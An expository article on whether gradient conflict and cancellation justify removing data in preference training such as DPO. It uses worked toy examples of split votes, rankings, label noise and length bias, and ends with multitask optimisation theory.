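# Gradient conflict as a reason to remove alignment training data

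## Preference training, gradients and the reasons given for removing data

Gradient conflict occurs when a small change to a model's parameters improves it on one training example and makes it worse on another. In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards responses that people, or other models standing in for people, judge to be better. Papers on preference training often cite conflict, cancellation or interference between gradients as a reason to delete examples from the data. This reasoning relies on a short, correct piece of calculus and on further steps that need more support than the papers usually give.

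### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

In preference training, each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that an annotator chose (the winner), and a response $y_l$ that the annotator rejected (the loser). The pair records which response the annotator preferred, but not how much better it was or whether another annotator would have agreed.

To learn from orders, one needs some account of how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also apply to sports tournaments. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ at

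$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs. They then train the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. They began from the known solution to the penalised problem: the best model gives each response its probability under the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$.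 The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Write $\rho(y)$ for the probability that the trained model, $\pi_\theta$, gives to a response, divided by the probability that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives to it. Solving for the reward then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \rho(y) + \log Z(x)\big).$$

The constant $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Both responses share the prompt, so it drops out of the reward gap, and what remains is a quantity one can compute from the language model itself. That quantity, up to the factor $\beta$, is the margin:

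$$m = \log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l).$$

The margin $m$ measures how far the trained model, relative to its starting point, favours the chosen response over the rejected one. The loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on one pair is $\ell = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) also leaves $\beta$ outside the margin, while *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes it as a factor. Before training, the model equals its reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same loss, $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

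Most of what follows depends on the gradient of this loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\, (a - b),$$

where $a$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability under the trained model and $b$ is the gradient of the rejected response's. The bracket in the formula gives the direction of a training step, which raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and it is large when the model favors the rejected response more than the starting model did. The weight is 0.88 at $\beta m = -2$, 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at $+2$, and below 0.02 at $+4$. A pair that the model has learned therefore has less effect on training, though its weight never reaches zero. Because the margin $m$ is measured relative to the starting model, it can be positive even when the model still gives the rejected response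 the higher probability, if training has narrowed the gap.

DPO is three years old and still common; Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, describe it as a widely used approach.

### What a step on one example does to another

Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss on example $i$. It is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Training steps the opposite way, from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number. To see what this does to some other example $j$, approximate the loss on $j$ by a straight line around the current parameters:

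$$\ell_j(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx \ell_j(\theta) - \eta\, g_i \cdot g_j .$$

A gradient step on $i$ changes the loss on $j$ by about minus the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. The step therefore lowers the loss on $j$ if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built a method called TracIn on this rule. It adds up the inner products over training to estimate how much each training example raised or lowered the loss on a chosen test example. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents the rule in the same form. Garima and colleagues call examples with a positive total "proponents" and those with a negative total "opponents". They chose these words over the older "helpful" and "harmful" because the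 test example may itself be mislabelled, in which case a correct training example can be its opponent.

Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) tests for this using cosine similarity, which always has the same sign as the inner product. The paper proposed keeping all the data and projecting away the conflicting part of a gradient. Conflict is different from cancellation, in which gradients, or parts of them, sum to zero at a given point in training.

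Training on two examples together can lower the loss on both even when their gradients conflict. Suppose a model has two parameters and the examples have gradients $g_1 = (3, 1)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 2)$. Their inner product is $-3 + 2 = -1$, so a small step on either example alone raises the loss on the other. The first entries partly cancel in the sum, $(2, 3)$, but the sum has inner product 9 with $g_1$ and 4 with $g_2$, so a small step on both examples together lowers both losses.

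For two preference pairs the inner product splits up conveniently. Let $w_i$ be the weight $\sigma(-\beta m_i)$ and $d_i$ the bracketed difference of log-probability gradients. Then

$$g_i \cdot g_j = \beta^2\, w_i\, w_j\, (d_i \cdot d_j).$$

The weights are positive, so whether two pairs conflict depends only on $d_i$ and $d_j$, but the strength of the conflict also depends on the weights. When the model already ranks two conflicting pairs correctly by a wide margin, their weights are small, and training on one has little effect on the other.

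The rule is local and first-order, so it omits terms of order $\eta^2$, which matter when steps are large. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Garima and colleagues point out that the formula changes under optimizers such as Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, and that a raw inner product can then have the wrong sign. Every $g_i$ also depends on the current parameters, so two examples that conflict at step 100 may agree by step 1,000, and the formula does not predict such changes.

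### Four arguments for removal

Papers that remove data on gradient grounds rely on four different arguments, and they do not always keep them apart.

One reason given for removing a preference example is that it cancels against others. In an illustration from *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), annotators are asked whether the availability of overseas products is good for the country, and one prefers the response that says yes while another prefers the response that says no. This is a contested pair, meaning two responses to one prompt that different people, or different criteria, rank in opposite orders. If both labels enter the data, their gradients contain the same difference $d$ with opposite signs. At the start of training each is weighted by one half, so the two gradients sum to exactly zero, although the losses do not cancel because both are positive. This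 is not enough to show that the labels only add noise and should be deleted. Yao and colleagues are also concerned about the cancellation, but they propose keeping both labels and making each one conditional on the opinion behind it. Rankings cause a weaker form of the problem. If A beats B and B beats C, training lowers B's probability on the first pair and raises it on the second. Gambashidze, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) gave this as their reason for removing such middle-ranked images in *Aligning Diffusion Models with Noise-Conditioned Perception*.

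An example's gradient may instead oppose the consensus direction, which is an average or combined gradient of the training data. Suppose a batch holds eight pairs, and annotators chose the more detailed response in seven of them and the brief one in the eighth. The eighth gradient may well point against the average. If it does, the method in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) would drop that pair from the current step. It scores each example by the inner product of its gradient with the batch's mean gradient, and removes examples with negative scores before the update. The paper justifies this by explicitly assuming that if learning is effective, beneficial examples should form the majority of a batch, so an example that opposes the batch's direction is detrimental to the current step. The argument depends entirely on this assumption, because a wrong label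 and a correct but unusual one can produce the same negative score.

The mean gradient can also point against the majority. If the eight gradients are single numbers, with seven at $+1$ and one at $-1$, the mean is $0.75$ and the odd pair is removed. If the odd gradient is ten times larger, at $-10$, the mean becomes $-0.375$, so the odd pair scores positive and stays, while the other seven score negative. Jia and colleagues recognise part of this problem, which they call self-protection, and offer a variant that leaves each example out of its own reference direction. In this toy batch, the variant removes all eight pairs.

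A third line of argument judges examples by a target direction, which is the gradient of a separately chosen objective such as the loss on a validation set. For example, annotators may choose the longer of two answers when the developer also wants answers to stay short. Training on that pair is likely to make answers longer, so the pair looks harmful when compared with a gradient that represents brevity. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* sets up this kind of clash, with a separate scorer for length or safety alongside the preference labels. But a disagreement between label and scorer doesn't guarantee a negative inner product between the gradients, because that also depends on the model.

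Zhang and colleagues write out an influence score for DPO, which estimates how training on one preference pair changes the loss on a validation set of pairs. The full version contains the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, which takes too much computation for a large model, so they replace that matrix with the identity. This reduces the score to the inner product from the one-step rule, between the pair's gradient and the average validation gradient. The score depends on the model as well as the pair, so a pair that helps one model can hurt another. It can also be no better than the validation set, which Zhang and colleagues regard as an imperfect stand-in for what people prefer.

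The remaining argument concerns a single pair whose two responses interfere with each other or yield almost no gradient. In the extreme case, the two responses are identical, so the bracket in the DPO gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) describes removing such pairs from a set of reasoning problems, but it identifies them by whether the final answers match, and different chains of reasoning can reach the same answer without having the same gradient. Near-identical responses are more common. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one at a time, each given those before it. If two responses open with the same tokens, the terms for those tokens are equal and cancel. Fodeh and colleagues study structured records that share almost all of their formatting and differ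 in a few labels, and argue that the training signal gets diluted across tokens that do not matter.

Interference needs a little more algebra. Let $a$ and $b$ again be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, apply the first-order approximation to a DPO step and find

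$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \approx C\,(\|a\|^2 - a \cdot b), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \approx C\,(a \cdot b - \|b\|^2),$$

with $C$ a positive number. The margin changes by $C\|a - b\|^2$, which is never negative, so a small enough step does widen it. The individual probabilities are less well behaved. With $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (2, 1)$, the chosen response's log-probability falls by $C$ and the rejected one's by $3C$. The margin grows by $2C$ while the model becomes less likely to give the answer that the annotator chose. If $b$ were the shorter vector, both could rise. Note the sign: this trouble comes from a large *positive* inner product between $a$ and $b$, because DPO pushes the two responses in opposite directions. It is the reverse of the conflict between examples defined above, although papers use similar words for both.

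When the chosen response loses probability, other responses must gain it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give the example of training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", which can make "Yes" more likely. They conclude that developers should favour pairs with clearly distinct responses and filter out pairs whose responses the model represents too similarly.

In practice, papers conflate different reasons for removing data. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models for reading text from images, warns in its filtering policy of "contradictory signals in the DPO gradient" from pairs of two poor responses, and of optimization conflict from pairs with small margins. But a single pair has only one gradient, which can be weak or have two halves that interfere with each other. It can be contradictory only in relation to another example or a separate goal.

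### From a step to an objective

An inner product at one point in training describes a single step, whereas removing data changes the function being minimised. Training on the full set minimises $\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$, while training without some subset $S$ minimises $\sum_{i \notin S} \ell_i(\theta)$, which will usually have its minimum somewhere else. The one-step rule does not establish that the new minimum is better overall, or even that it is better for the examples the filter was meant to protect.

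Some proponents of gradient-based selection are careful about this. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose pairs whose DPO step should raise a given user's satisfaction. They call their supporting results "deliberately local" and do not claim that every selected pair improves the overall objective. They write that training on pairs picked by a rule optimizes a "selection-tilted objective", which they regard as acceptable. It may be acceptable, depending on how the selection rule changes the objective.

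Whether gradient conflict at a training step is good evidence for changing the objective by removing data depends largely on what the filter removes besides noise. It may remove minority views, ties and middle-ranked responses, as well as examples that correct a bad habit. Suppose that in most pairs the better answer is also the longer one. A model can then do well by learning to write long answers. The few pairs in which a short, correct answer beats a long, wrong one may have gradients that oppose the rest of the batch, but they are the only pairs from which the model could learn that length doesn't make an answer better.

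## What removing cancelling pairs does to the solution

Deleting examples whose gradients cancel leaves the next training step unchanged if the developer sums the loss over examples. It can still change where training ends up, because gradients that cancel at one setting of the parameters usually stop cancelling once the parameters change. Three cases are small enough to work out by hand. They all set $\beta = 1$, so the margin $m$ equals the gap in reward. For any other $\beta$, the DPO margins scale by $1/\beta$.

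### Seven votes against three

Suppose ten people compare the same two answers, A and B. Seven choose A and three choose B. Let $m$ be the margin in favour of A. Each vote for A adds $-\log\sigma(m)$ to the loss and each vote for B adds $-\log\sigma(-m)$, so the total loss and its slope are

$$L(m) = -7\log\sigma(m) - 3\log\sigma(-m), \qquad L'(m) = 10\,\sigma(m) - 7.$$

The slope is zero where $\sigma(m) = 0.7$, which means $m = \ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. At that margin the model gives A a 70% chance of beating B, the same as A's share of the vote.

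If we match each vote for B with a vote for A, the two gradients in each pair are exactly opposite at margin zero, so a filter that looks for cancellation would delete all three pairs. Four votes for A remain, and the slope becomes $4\sigma(m) - 4$. At $m = 0$ the slope is $-2$ with or without the filter, so the first step is the same. At $m = 0.85$ the full data give a slope of zero, while the filtered data still give $-1.2$. The filtered slope is negative at every finite margin, so the best margin is infinite. Gradient descent on the four votes, with a learning rate of 0.1, reaches a margin of about 6 after a thousand steps, where the predicted probability that A beats B is above 99%.

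The deleted votes added curvature to the loss. With $n$ votes, the second derivative of the loss is $n\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which at margin zero is 2.5 for ten votes and 1 for four. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, so its first step from zero would move the margin to 0.8 with all ten votes and to 2 with the remaining four. Near zero, the loss from a single cancelling pair is about $2\log 2 + m^2/4$, which penalises moving the margin in either direction. The six deleted votes therefore limit how strongly the model can come to favour A, even though they express no net preference.

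A vote of 52 to 48 leaves the same four votes after filtering as a vote of 7 to 3, although the margin that minimizes its loss before filtering is only 0.08. After filtering, a near tie among a hundred people gives the same training data as a unanimous vote of four. A 50–50 split leaves no data at all, so the margin on that pair depends on what the model learns from other pairs. If the developer averages the loss instead of summing it, filtering also changes the first step. For the 7–3 vote, the slope at zero goes from $-0.2$ to $-0.5$, which makes the step 2.5 times as long.

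The same holds across a whole dataset. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted sum of divergences, one for each pair of responses. Each divergence measures how far the modelled preference probability is from the share of votes in the data, and its weight reflects how often the data compare that pair. In the ten-vote example, deleting the couples changes both the share, from 70% to 100%, and the number of comparisons, from ten to four. A lemma in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that each pair's contribution to the gradient is its true preference probability minus the modelled one, multiplied by the gradient of the reward gap. The contribution is therefore zero when the two probabilities match.

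A model trained on all ten votes will not necessarily give answer B 30% of the time, because the 70% vote for A determines the reward gap, and $\beta$ controls how that gap affects the outputs. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are 7 to 3 at $\beta = 1$, but about 4,800 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. Developers who want a model to voice minority opinions in proportion therefore need more than the full data.

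Yao and colleagues want just that. When they trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B with DPO on survey opinions, the margins rose for test pairs whose chosen response expressed the majority view, while the margins for minority pairs stayed negative and fell further. They attribute this to conflicting preferences. Some of this effect is unavoidable for a single contested pair. The minority's margin is the negative of the majority's, so a perfect fit to seven votes against three gives the minority a margin of $-0.85$. Deleting the cancelling votes would not help the minority, because only four majority votes would remain and the best-fitting margin for B would be minus infinity. This example is only loosely comparable to their data, because their questions have several possible opinions.

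### Unanimous labels

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) analysed what DPO does with unanimous labels in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can match the data only with an infinite reward gap between them. The optimal model then gives B zero probability, however large $\beta$ is, so the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which $\beta$ is supposed to control, has no effect on the solution.

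They confirmed this in a toy problem with three possible responses and one label for each of the three pairs, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength they tried. They suggest that the older method with a separate reward model is less affected, because in practice the reward model underfits and its reward gaps stay finite.

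Agreement among a few annotators is weak evidence that everyone would agree. If 80% of people prefer A, three random annotators will all choose A about half the time. A dataset with one label per pair can't show disagreement on any pair, even when people disagree. In such data, the margins stay moderate only because training stops early, or because pairs share parameters and some push those parameters in opposite directions. Removing pairs because they oppose each other weakens this second limit on the margins.

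The paper's remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, $(m - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, which gives every pair a finite target margin. With $\beta = 1$, the target is 0.5. The best margin is then 0.2 for seven votes against three, and 0.5 for the four votes left after filtering. Filtering therefore still makes the margin 2.5 times as large.

### Error or dissent

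A defender of the filter can reply that the three votes for B were mistakes. If all ten people really preferred A and three of them clicked the wrong button, 7 to 3 is the wrong target and a large margin is what the developer should want. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, worked out how to train under this assumption. In their model chance reverses each label with a known probability $\varepsilon$, below one half. They replace the loss on each label with

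$$\hat\ell = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{as labelled}} - \varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{reversed}}}{1 - 2\varepsilon},$$

and prove that its average over random flips equals the loss on the correct label. Applying this to the ten votes gives a corrected count that depends on the assumed flip rate.

| Assumed flip rate | Corrected vote, A to B | Fitted probability that A wins | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
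| 0% | 7 to 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 7.5 to 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 8.3 to 1.7 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 30% | 10 to 0 | 1.00 | infinite |

At a flip rate of 30%, the corrected loss equals the loss on ten unanimous votes, which is 2.5 times the loss on the four surviving votes. Removing cancelling pairs is therefore the right correction if all the dissenting votes are errors, but it overcorrects at any lower flip rate. The votes alone don't determine which row of the table applies, because a true share of 70% with no errors and a true share of 100% with 30% errors both predict seven votes against three.

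The problem is harder still with a single label per pair. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) consider an idealised judge who knows the true preference probabilities and must decide from one label whether someone reversed it. If a reversal is as likely as not beforehand, the judge's lowest possible error rate on a pair with margin $m$ is $1/(1+e^{|m|})$. For a pair on which people split 70 to 30, that is 30%. Identifying every reversed label among $n$ comparisons requires margins of order $\log n$. For 20,000 comparisons that is about 10, a margin found only on pairs where almost everyone agrees. On contested pairs, an unusual label may be an honest minority view or a mistake, and the judge can't tell which from the label alone. Asking the same annotator again would help, since a settled opinion is more likely to recur than a random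 slip.

When the errors are random and their rate is known, the correction can work well. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and reversed 40% of the preference labels at random. DPO with clean labels achieved a mean reward of 0.99. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO achieved 0.88 and the corrected loss achieved 0.99. The test was favourable because they had first discarded pairs with close rewards, so every remaining pair had a clear right answer and there was no legitimate disagreement for the correction to remove. The correction also requires more labels. Their bound on the estimation error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so with 30% of labels flipped, one needs about six times as many for the same accuracy.

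They also tested an older method, conservative DPO, which adds a reversed copy of every pair with weight $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.3$ gives a unanimous pair the 7-to-3 loss, so it adds the term that a cancellation filter removes. This keeps the margins finite, but it did worse than ordinary DPO in the film-review test, with a reward of 0.83. To be useful, opposing gradients need to reflect something about the preferences, not just restrain training.

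Luo and colleagues ran a newer test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of nearly 20,000 labels and used a reward model to compare the resulting models with one trained by DPO on the original labels. Ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% at 10% flips to 34.5% at 30%. The correction from Chowdhury and colleagues, given the true flip rate, fell from 49.4% to 40.0%. The new method, which gives less weight to labels that the trained model strongly contradicts, stayed between 53% and 56%.

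Wrong labels clearly do damage, and acting on individual labels can limit it. But the method's success does not mean that it found the errors. It flagged 30–31% of the reversed labels and 11–13% of the others, so the researchers had reversed at most half of the labels it flagged. It also beat ordinary DPO, with a win rate of 52.8%, when they had reversed no labels, so some of the gain comes from something other than catching reversed labels.

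Disagreement with the majority also tends to concentrate on particular subjects or qualities, and methods that look for labels the model contradicts handle such patterns poorly. Luo and colleagues simulated label reversals that depended on one feature of the responses. The angle between the estimated and true directions of preference was 0.59 for ordinary DPO and 0.57 for their method, compared with 0.15 for a fit in which the labels to correct were known. The fitted model had learned part of the pattern, so it no longer contradicted the reversed labels.

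### The middle of a ranking

When preference pairs come from a ranking, cancellation between them can look like contradiction. Suppose annotators rank three images $x_3$ over $x_2$ over $x_1$, and the dataset holds the two neighbouring pairs, $x_3$ over $x_2$ and $x_2$ over $x_1$. Gambashidze and colleagues call such examples contradictory because the terms for $x_2$ "partially cancel each other out, adding noise instead of a clear signal".

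Treat the three rewards $r_1, r_2, r_3$ as numbers that training can adjust freely. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes them by

$$\Delta r_3 = \eta\,\sigma(r_2 - r_3), \qquad \Delta r_2 = \eta\,\big[\sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \sigma(r_2 - r_3)\big], \qquad \Delta r_1 = -\eta\,\sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

At the start all rewards are zero and every $\sigma$ equals one half, so the terms for $x_2$ cancel exactly. A single step raises the reward of image $x_3$, lowers that of $x_1$ and leaves that of $x_2$ unchanged. This produces the correct ranking, because $x_2$ belongs in the middle.

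The terms stop cancelling if the reward of $x_2$ drifts from the midpoint between its neighbours. Suppose $r_3 = 2$ and $r_1 = -2$, and $r_2$ has moved up to 1, perhaps because of training on other prompts. The pair with $x_1$ has a margin of 3 and pushes $r_2$ up with a weight of 0.05. The pair with $x_3$ has a margin of 1 and pushes $r_2$ down with a weight of 0.27. The net push is down, towards the midpoint. If $r_2$ had drifted to $-1$, the net push would be equally strong but upwards. The two pairs therefore act as a restoring force that holds $r_2$ between $r_1$ and $r_3$ and is zero only at the midpoint. This force acts on the reward of $x_2$, and the probability of $x_2$ can still fall as $x_3$ gains probability.

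Gambashidze and colleagues are right in one practical respect. If the two pairs land in different batches, $x_2$ goes down in one step and up in another, which adds variance to training. But a single set of rewards satisfies both pairs, so they do not contradict each other. The labels would contradict each other only if they formed a cycle, for example if a third label preferred $x_1$ to $x_3$. Then every image would win once and lose once, all the gradients would cancel at the start, and a Bradley–Terry model could do no better than equal rewards. The terms for $x_2$ are the same in both cases at the start, so we can't use their cancellation to distinguish a ranking from a cycle.

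Both pairs contain $x_2$, so a rule that drops every pair with a middle-ranked item deletes the whole dataset. Another rule, like the one Gambashidze and colleagues applied to the Pick-a-Pic image dataset, keeps only pairs won by an outright winner. It keeps the pair in which $x_3$ beats $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ with no comparisons.

Pukdee and colleagues relate this loss to a standard measure of how well connected a graph is, where each response is a point and each comparison is a line between two points. Their bound on the error of the learned rewards is inversely proportional to this measure, which for a simple ranking problem is zero when the graph splits into separate pieces. Middle-ranked items often connect the top of a ranking to the bottom.

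In their simulations, poorly connected comparisons reliably gave low accuracy, but well-connected ones did not always give high accuracy. They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instruction-following. The two datasets with the weakest connections to the test data gave 74–75% accuracy, compared with 78% and 82% for the other two. The two lower-scoring datasets also focused on safety-related comparisons, so subject matter may explain much of the gap. The theory gives a stronger reason than this experiment to expect harm from removing the middle.

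### Two pairs that disagree about length

Cancellation between unrelated prompts is the most common case in a large dataset, and it can occur even when every label is correct. For example, a linear model might score an answer on two features, length and accuracy, with weights $v = (v_1, v_2)$. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the DPO gradient for such models. If $\delta$ is the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, the margin is $v \cdot \delta$, and a training step moves the weights along $\delta$ by an amount proportional to $\sigma(-v\cdot\delta)$.

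In the long-answer pair, annotators chose the longer and more accurate answer, with $\delta = (1, 0.5)$. In the short-answer pair, they chose the shorter and more accurate one, with $\delta = (-1, 0.5)$. The inner product of these differences is $-1 + 0.25 = -0.75$, so the gradients conflict whatever the weights are.

Any weights $(0, t)$ with $t$ positive still satisfy both pairs, giving each a margin of $0.5t$. Training on the two together finds such weights immediately, because the length components cancel in the sum and the accuracy components add. Length is the misleading feature, and the model learns to ignore it through this cancellation.

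If a filter removes the short-answer pair, the weights grow in proportion to $(1, 0.5)$, so the model gives length twice the weight of accuracy. Its margin is $1.25c$ on the long-answer pair and $-0.75c$ on the short-answer pair, for some positive $c$, so on the short-answer pair it scores the long, inaccurate answer higher. The first training step also widens the margin on the remaining pair 2.5 times as much as it would with both pairs, so a developer who watched only the training loss would think the filter had worked. A test set made up mostly of long correct answers would also hide much of the harm.

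Real datasets are seldom balanced, so suppose there are nine long-answer pairs and one short-answer pair. The update directions now add up to a multiple of $(8, 5)$, and the short-answer pair has a negative inner product with that sum. A filter that compares each example with the average would remove it. Without the filter, training favours length at first and the model gets the short-answer pair wrong. But the nine pairs contribute less to each update as the model learns them, while the short-answer pair contributes more because the model has it wrong. The weight on length rises to about 1.6 and then falls back towards $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9$, or about 1.1, while the weight on accuracy keeps growing. Once the accuracy weight passes about 3, the model ranks all ten pairs correctly.

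This recovery happens only with enough training. A run that stops early will still rank the short-answer pair wrongly, with or without the filter, and the pair's only visible effect will be to slow progress on the other nine. Developers can train for longer, collect more pairs of the rare kind or give them more weight. Removing these pairs makes the recovery impossible, because no remaining pair separates length from accuracy.

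### Cancellation at the optimum

If the total loss has its minimum at some finite setting of the parameters, its gradient there is zero. That gradient is the sum of the per-example gradients, so

$$\sum_i g_i = 0, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad g_i \cdot \sum_{j \neq i} g_j = -\|g_i\|^2 .$$

At the optimum, the example gradients sum to zero, so every example with a nonzero gradient conflicts with the sum of the others, whether the data is clean or noisy. (With an added penalty such as weight decay, the example gradients sum to minus the penalty's gradient instead.) Jia and colleagues' leave-one-out filter, which compares each example with the rest of its batch, would remove every example with a nonzero gradient if the batch had reached its optimum. Cancellation alone is not evidence of noise, because it occurs in any dataset whose examples jointly determine a finite solution.

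In the ten-vote example, each vote for A has a slope of $-0.3$ at the best margin and each vote for B has a slope of $+0.7$. The totals are $-2.1$ and $+2.1$. The dissenting votes have larger individual gradients because there are fewer of them, so a filter for large gradients that oppose the majority would select exactly those three votes.

The examples also cancel when no set of rewards can match all the vote shares. Pukdee and colleagues simulated such preferences and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 131,072 comparisons. Its preference probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the data followed the Bradley–Terry form. At the best fit, some pairs still push toward a larger reward gap and others toward a smaller one, and their gradients cancel. The gradient left on each pair is a sign that the model is too simple for the preferences, and deleting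 the pairs would hide that sign.

A case where the model can satisfy every label, as with the four votes for A or the two pairs about length, deserves more suspicion. No finite optimum exists, and the individual gradients shrink towards zero instead of cancelling. This is harmless if the labels are right, as they were for the two pairs about length, but for the four votes it is overfitting. A filter that removes conflicting examples until the remaining gradients all agree moves the data towards this condition, and the gradients alone do not show whether the agreement is real.

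Curvature can be misread in a similar way. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* scores each pair by its squared gradient divided by its curvature, and so gives low priority to pairs near a modelled probability of 50%, where curvature is highest. The paper does this for stability, and lower curvature does allow larger steps without overshooting. But curvature also stops the margin at 0.85 in the ten-vote example. Apart from a small constant in the denominator, the score is $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. At the best margin, each vote for B scores $7/3$ and each vote for A scores $3/7$, so this rule would favour the dissenting votes that a cancellation filter deletes. The paper works with mathematics problems, where a model that confidently disagrees with a checked answer is wrong, but on a matter of opinion such a disagreement may only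 mean that the annotator belongs to a minority.

### Gradients that are zero at every step

The argument for removal is sound when a pair's gradient is zero at every parameter setting, as it is when the two responses are identical. Removing such a pair saves computation and doesn't change the solution, although it rescales the remaining loss if the developer averages over pairs. An evenly split vote is different because its gradient is zero only when the margin is zero, and training on it pushes any other margin back toward zero.

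The opening tokens that two responses share cancel exactly in DPO. Fodeh and colleagues point out that DPO therefore provides no direct signal to raise the probability of those tokens if the starting model gives them too little. Once the responses diverge, a word that appears in both no longer cancels, because the text before it differs.

Reinforcement learning has a case that looks similar. In group-based methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model produces several responses to one prompt and a scorer gives each of them a reward $R_k$. The method subtracts the group's average reward $\bar R$ and updates the model with

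$$\sum_k (R_k - \bar R)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x).$$

If all the rewards are equal, every difference is zero, and so is this sum. Skipping the group saves computation and loses nothing from the policy-gradient term. However, the loss may also include a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which has its own gradient.

A group of attempts with equal rewards provides no signal, but a later group from the same prompt may. Suppose that the model solves a problem 10% of the time and makes eight attempts. All eight fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%, so the next eight have a 57% chance of including at least one success. At a success rate of 0.5%, about 96% of groups fail completely, but the success rate may rise as the model learns from other problems. A developer can safely skip the update for a group with equal rewards, but deleting the prompt from the dataset would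 also discard any signal from later groups.

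## What theory says about conflicting gradients in multitask learning

Some papers on data filtering cite *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* for the harm that conflicting gradients do, although its method removes no data. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* to explain why a language model trained on medicine or law gets worse at general tasks. They then propose to move the idea "from the optimizer to the data selection stage". The theory they borrow is about a different problem, in which one model learns several tasks that all matter.

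### Several tasks and one model

A network for a self-driving car might label the objects in a street scene and also estimate how far away they are. Each task $i$ has its own loss $L_i$, and the tasks share most or all of the parameters. The simplest way to train such a network is scalarization, which minimises a fixed weighted sum of the task losses. The same framework fits preference training if we treat each criterion (such as accuracy or brevity) or each group of annotators as a task.

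In *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, Sener and Koltun (2018) objected that when tasks compete, using a weighted sum of the task losses requires developers to know how much each task matters, and developers usually don't. Sener and Koltun aimed instead for Pareto optimality. A setting of the parameters is Pareto optimal if no other setting does at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

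To look for such a setting, they used the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Désidéri published in 2012. At each step it chooses nonnegative weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1 and make the combined gradient $v = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i$ as short as possible. The shortest such vector satisfies $g_i \cdot v \geq \|v\|^2$ for every task, so if $v$ is not zero, a small step against it lowers every loss. If $v$ is zero, no direction lowers all the losses to first order, and the algorithm stops at a Pareto stationary point. Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but some stationary points are not optimal.

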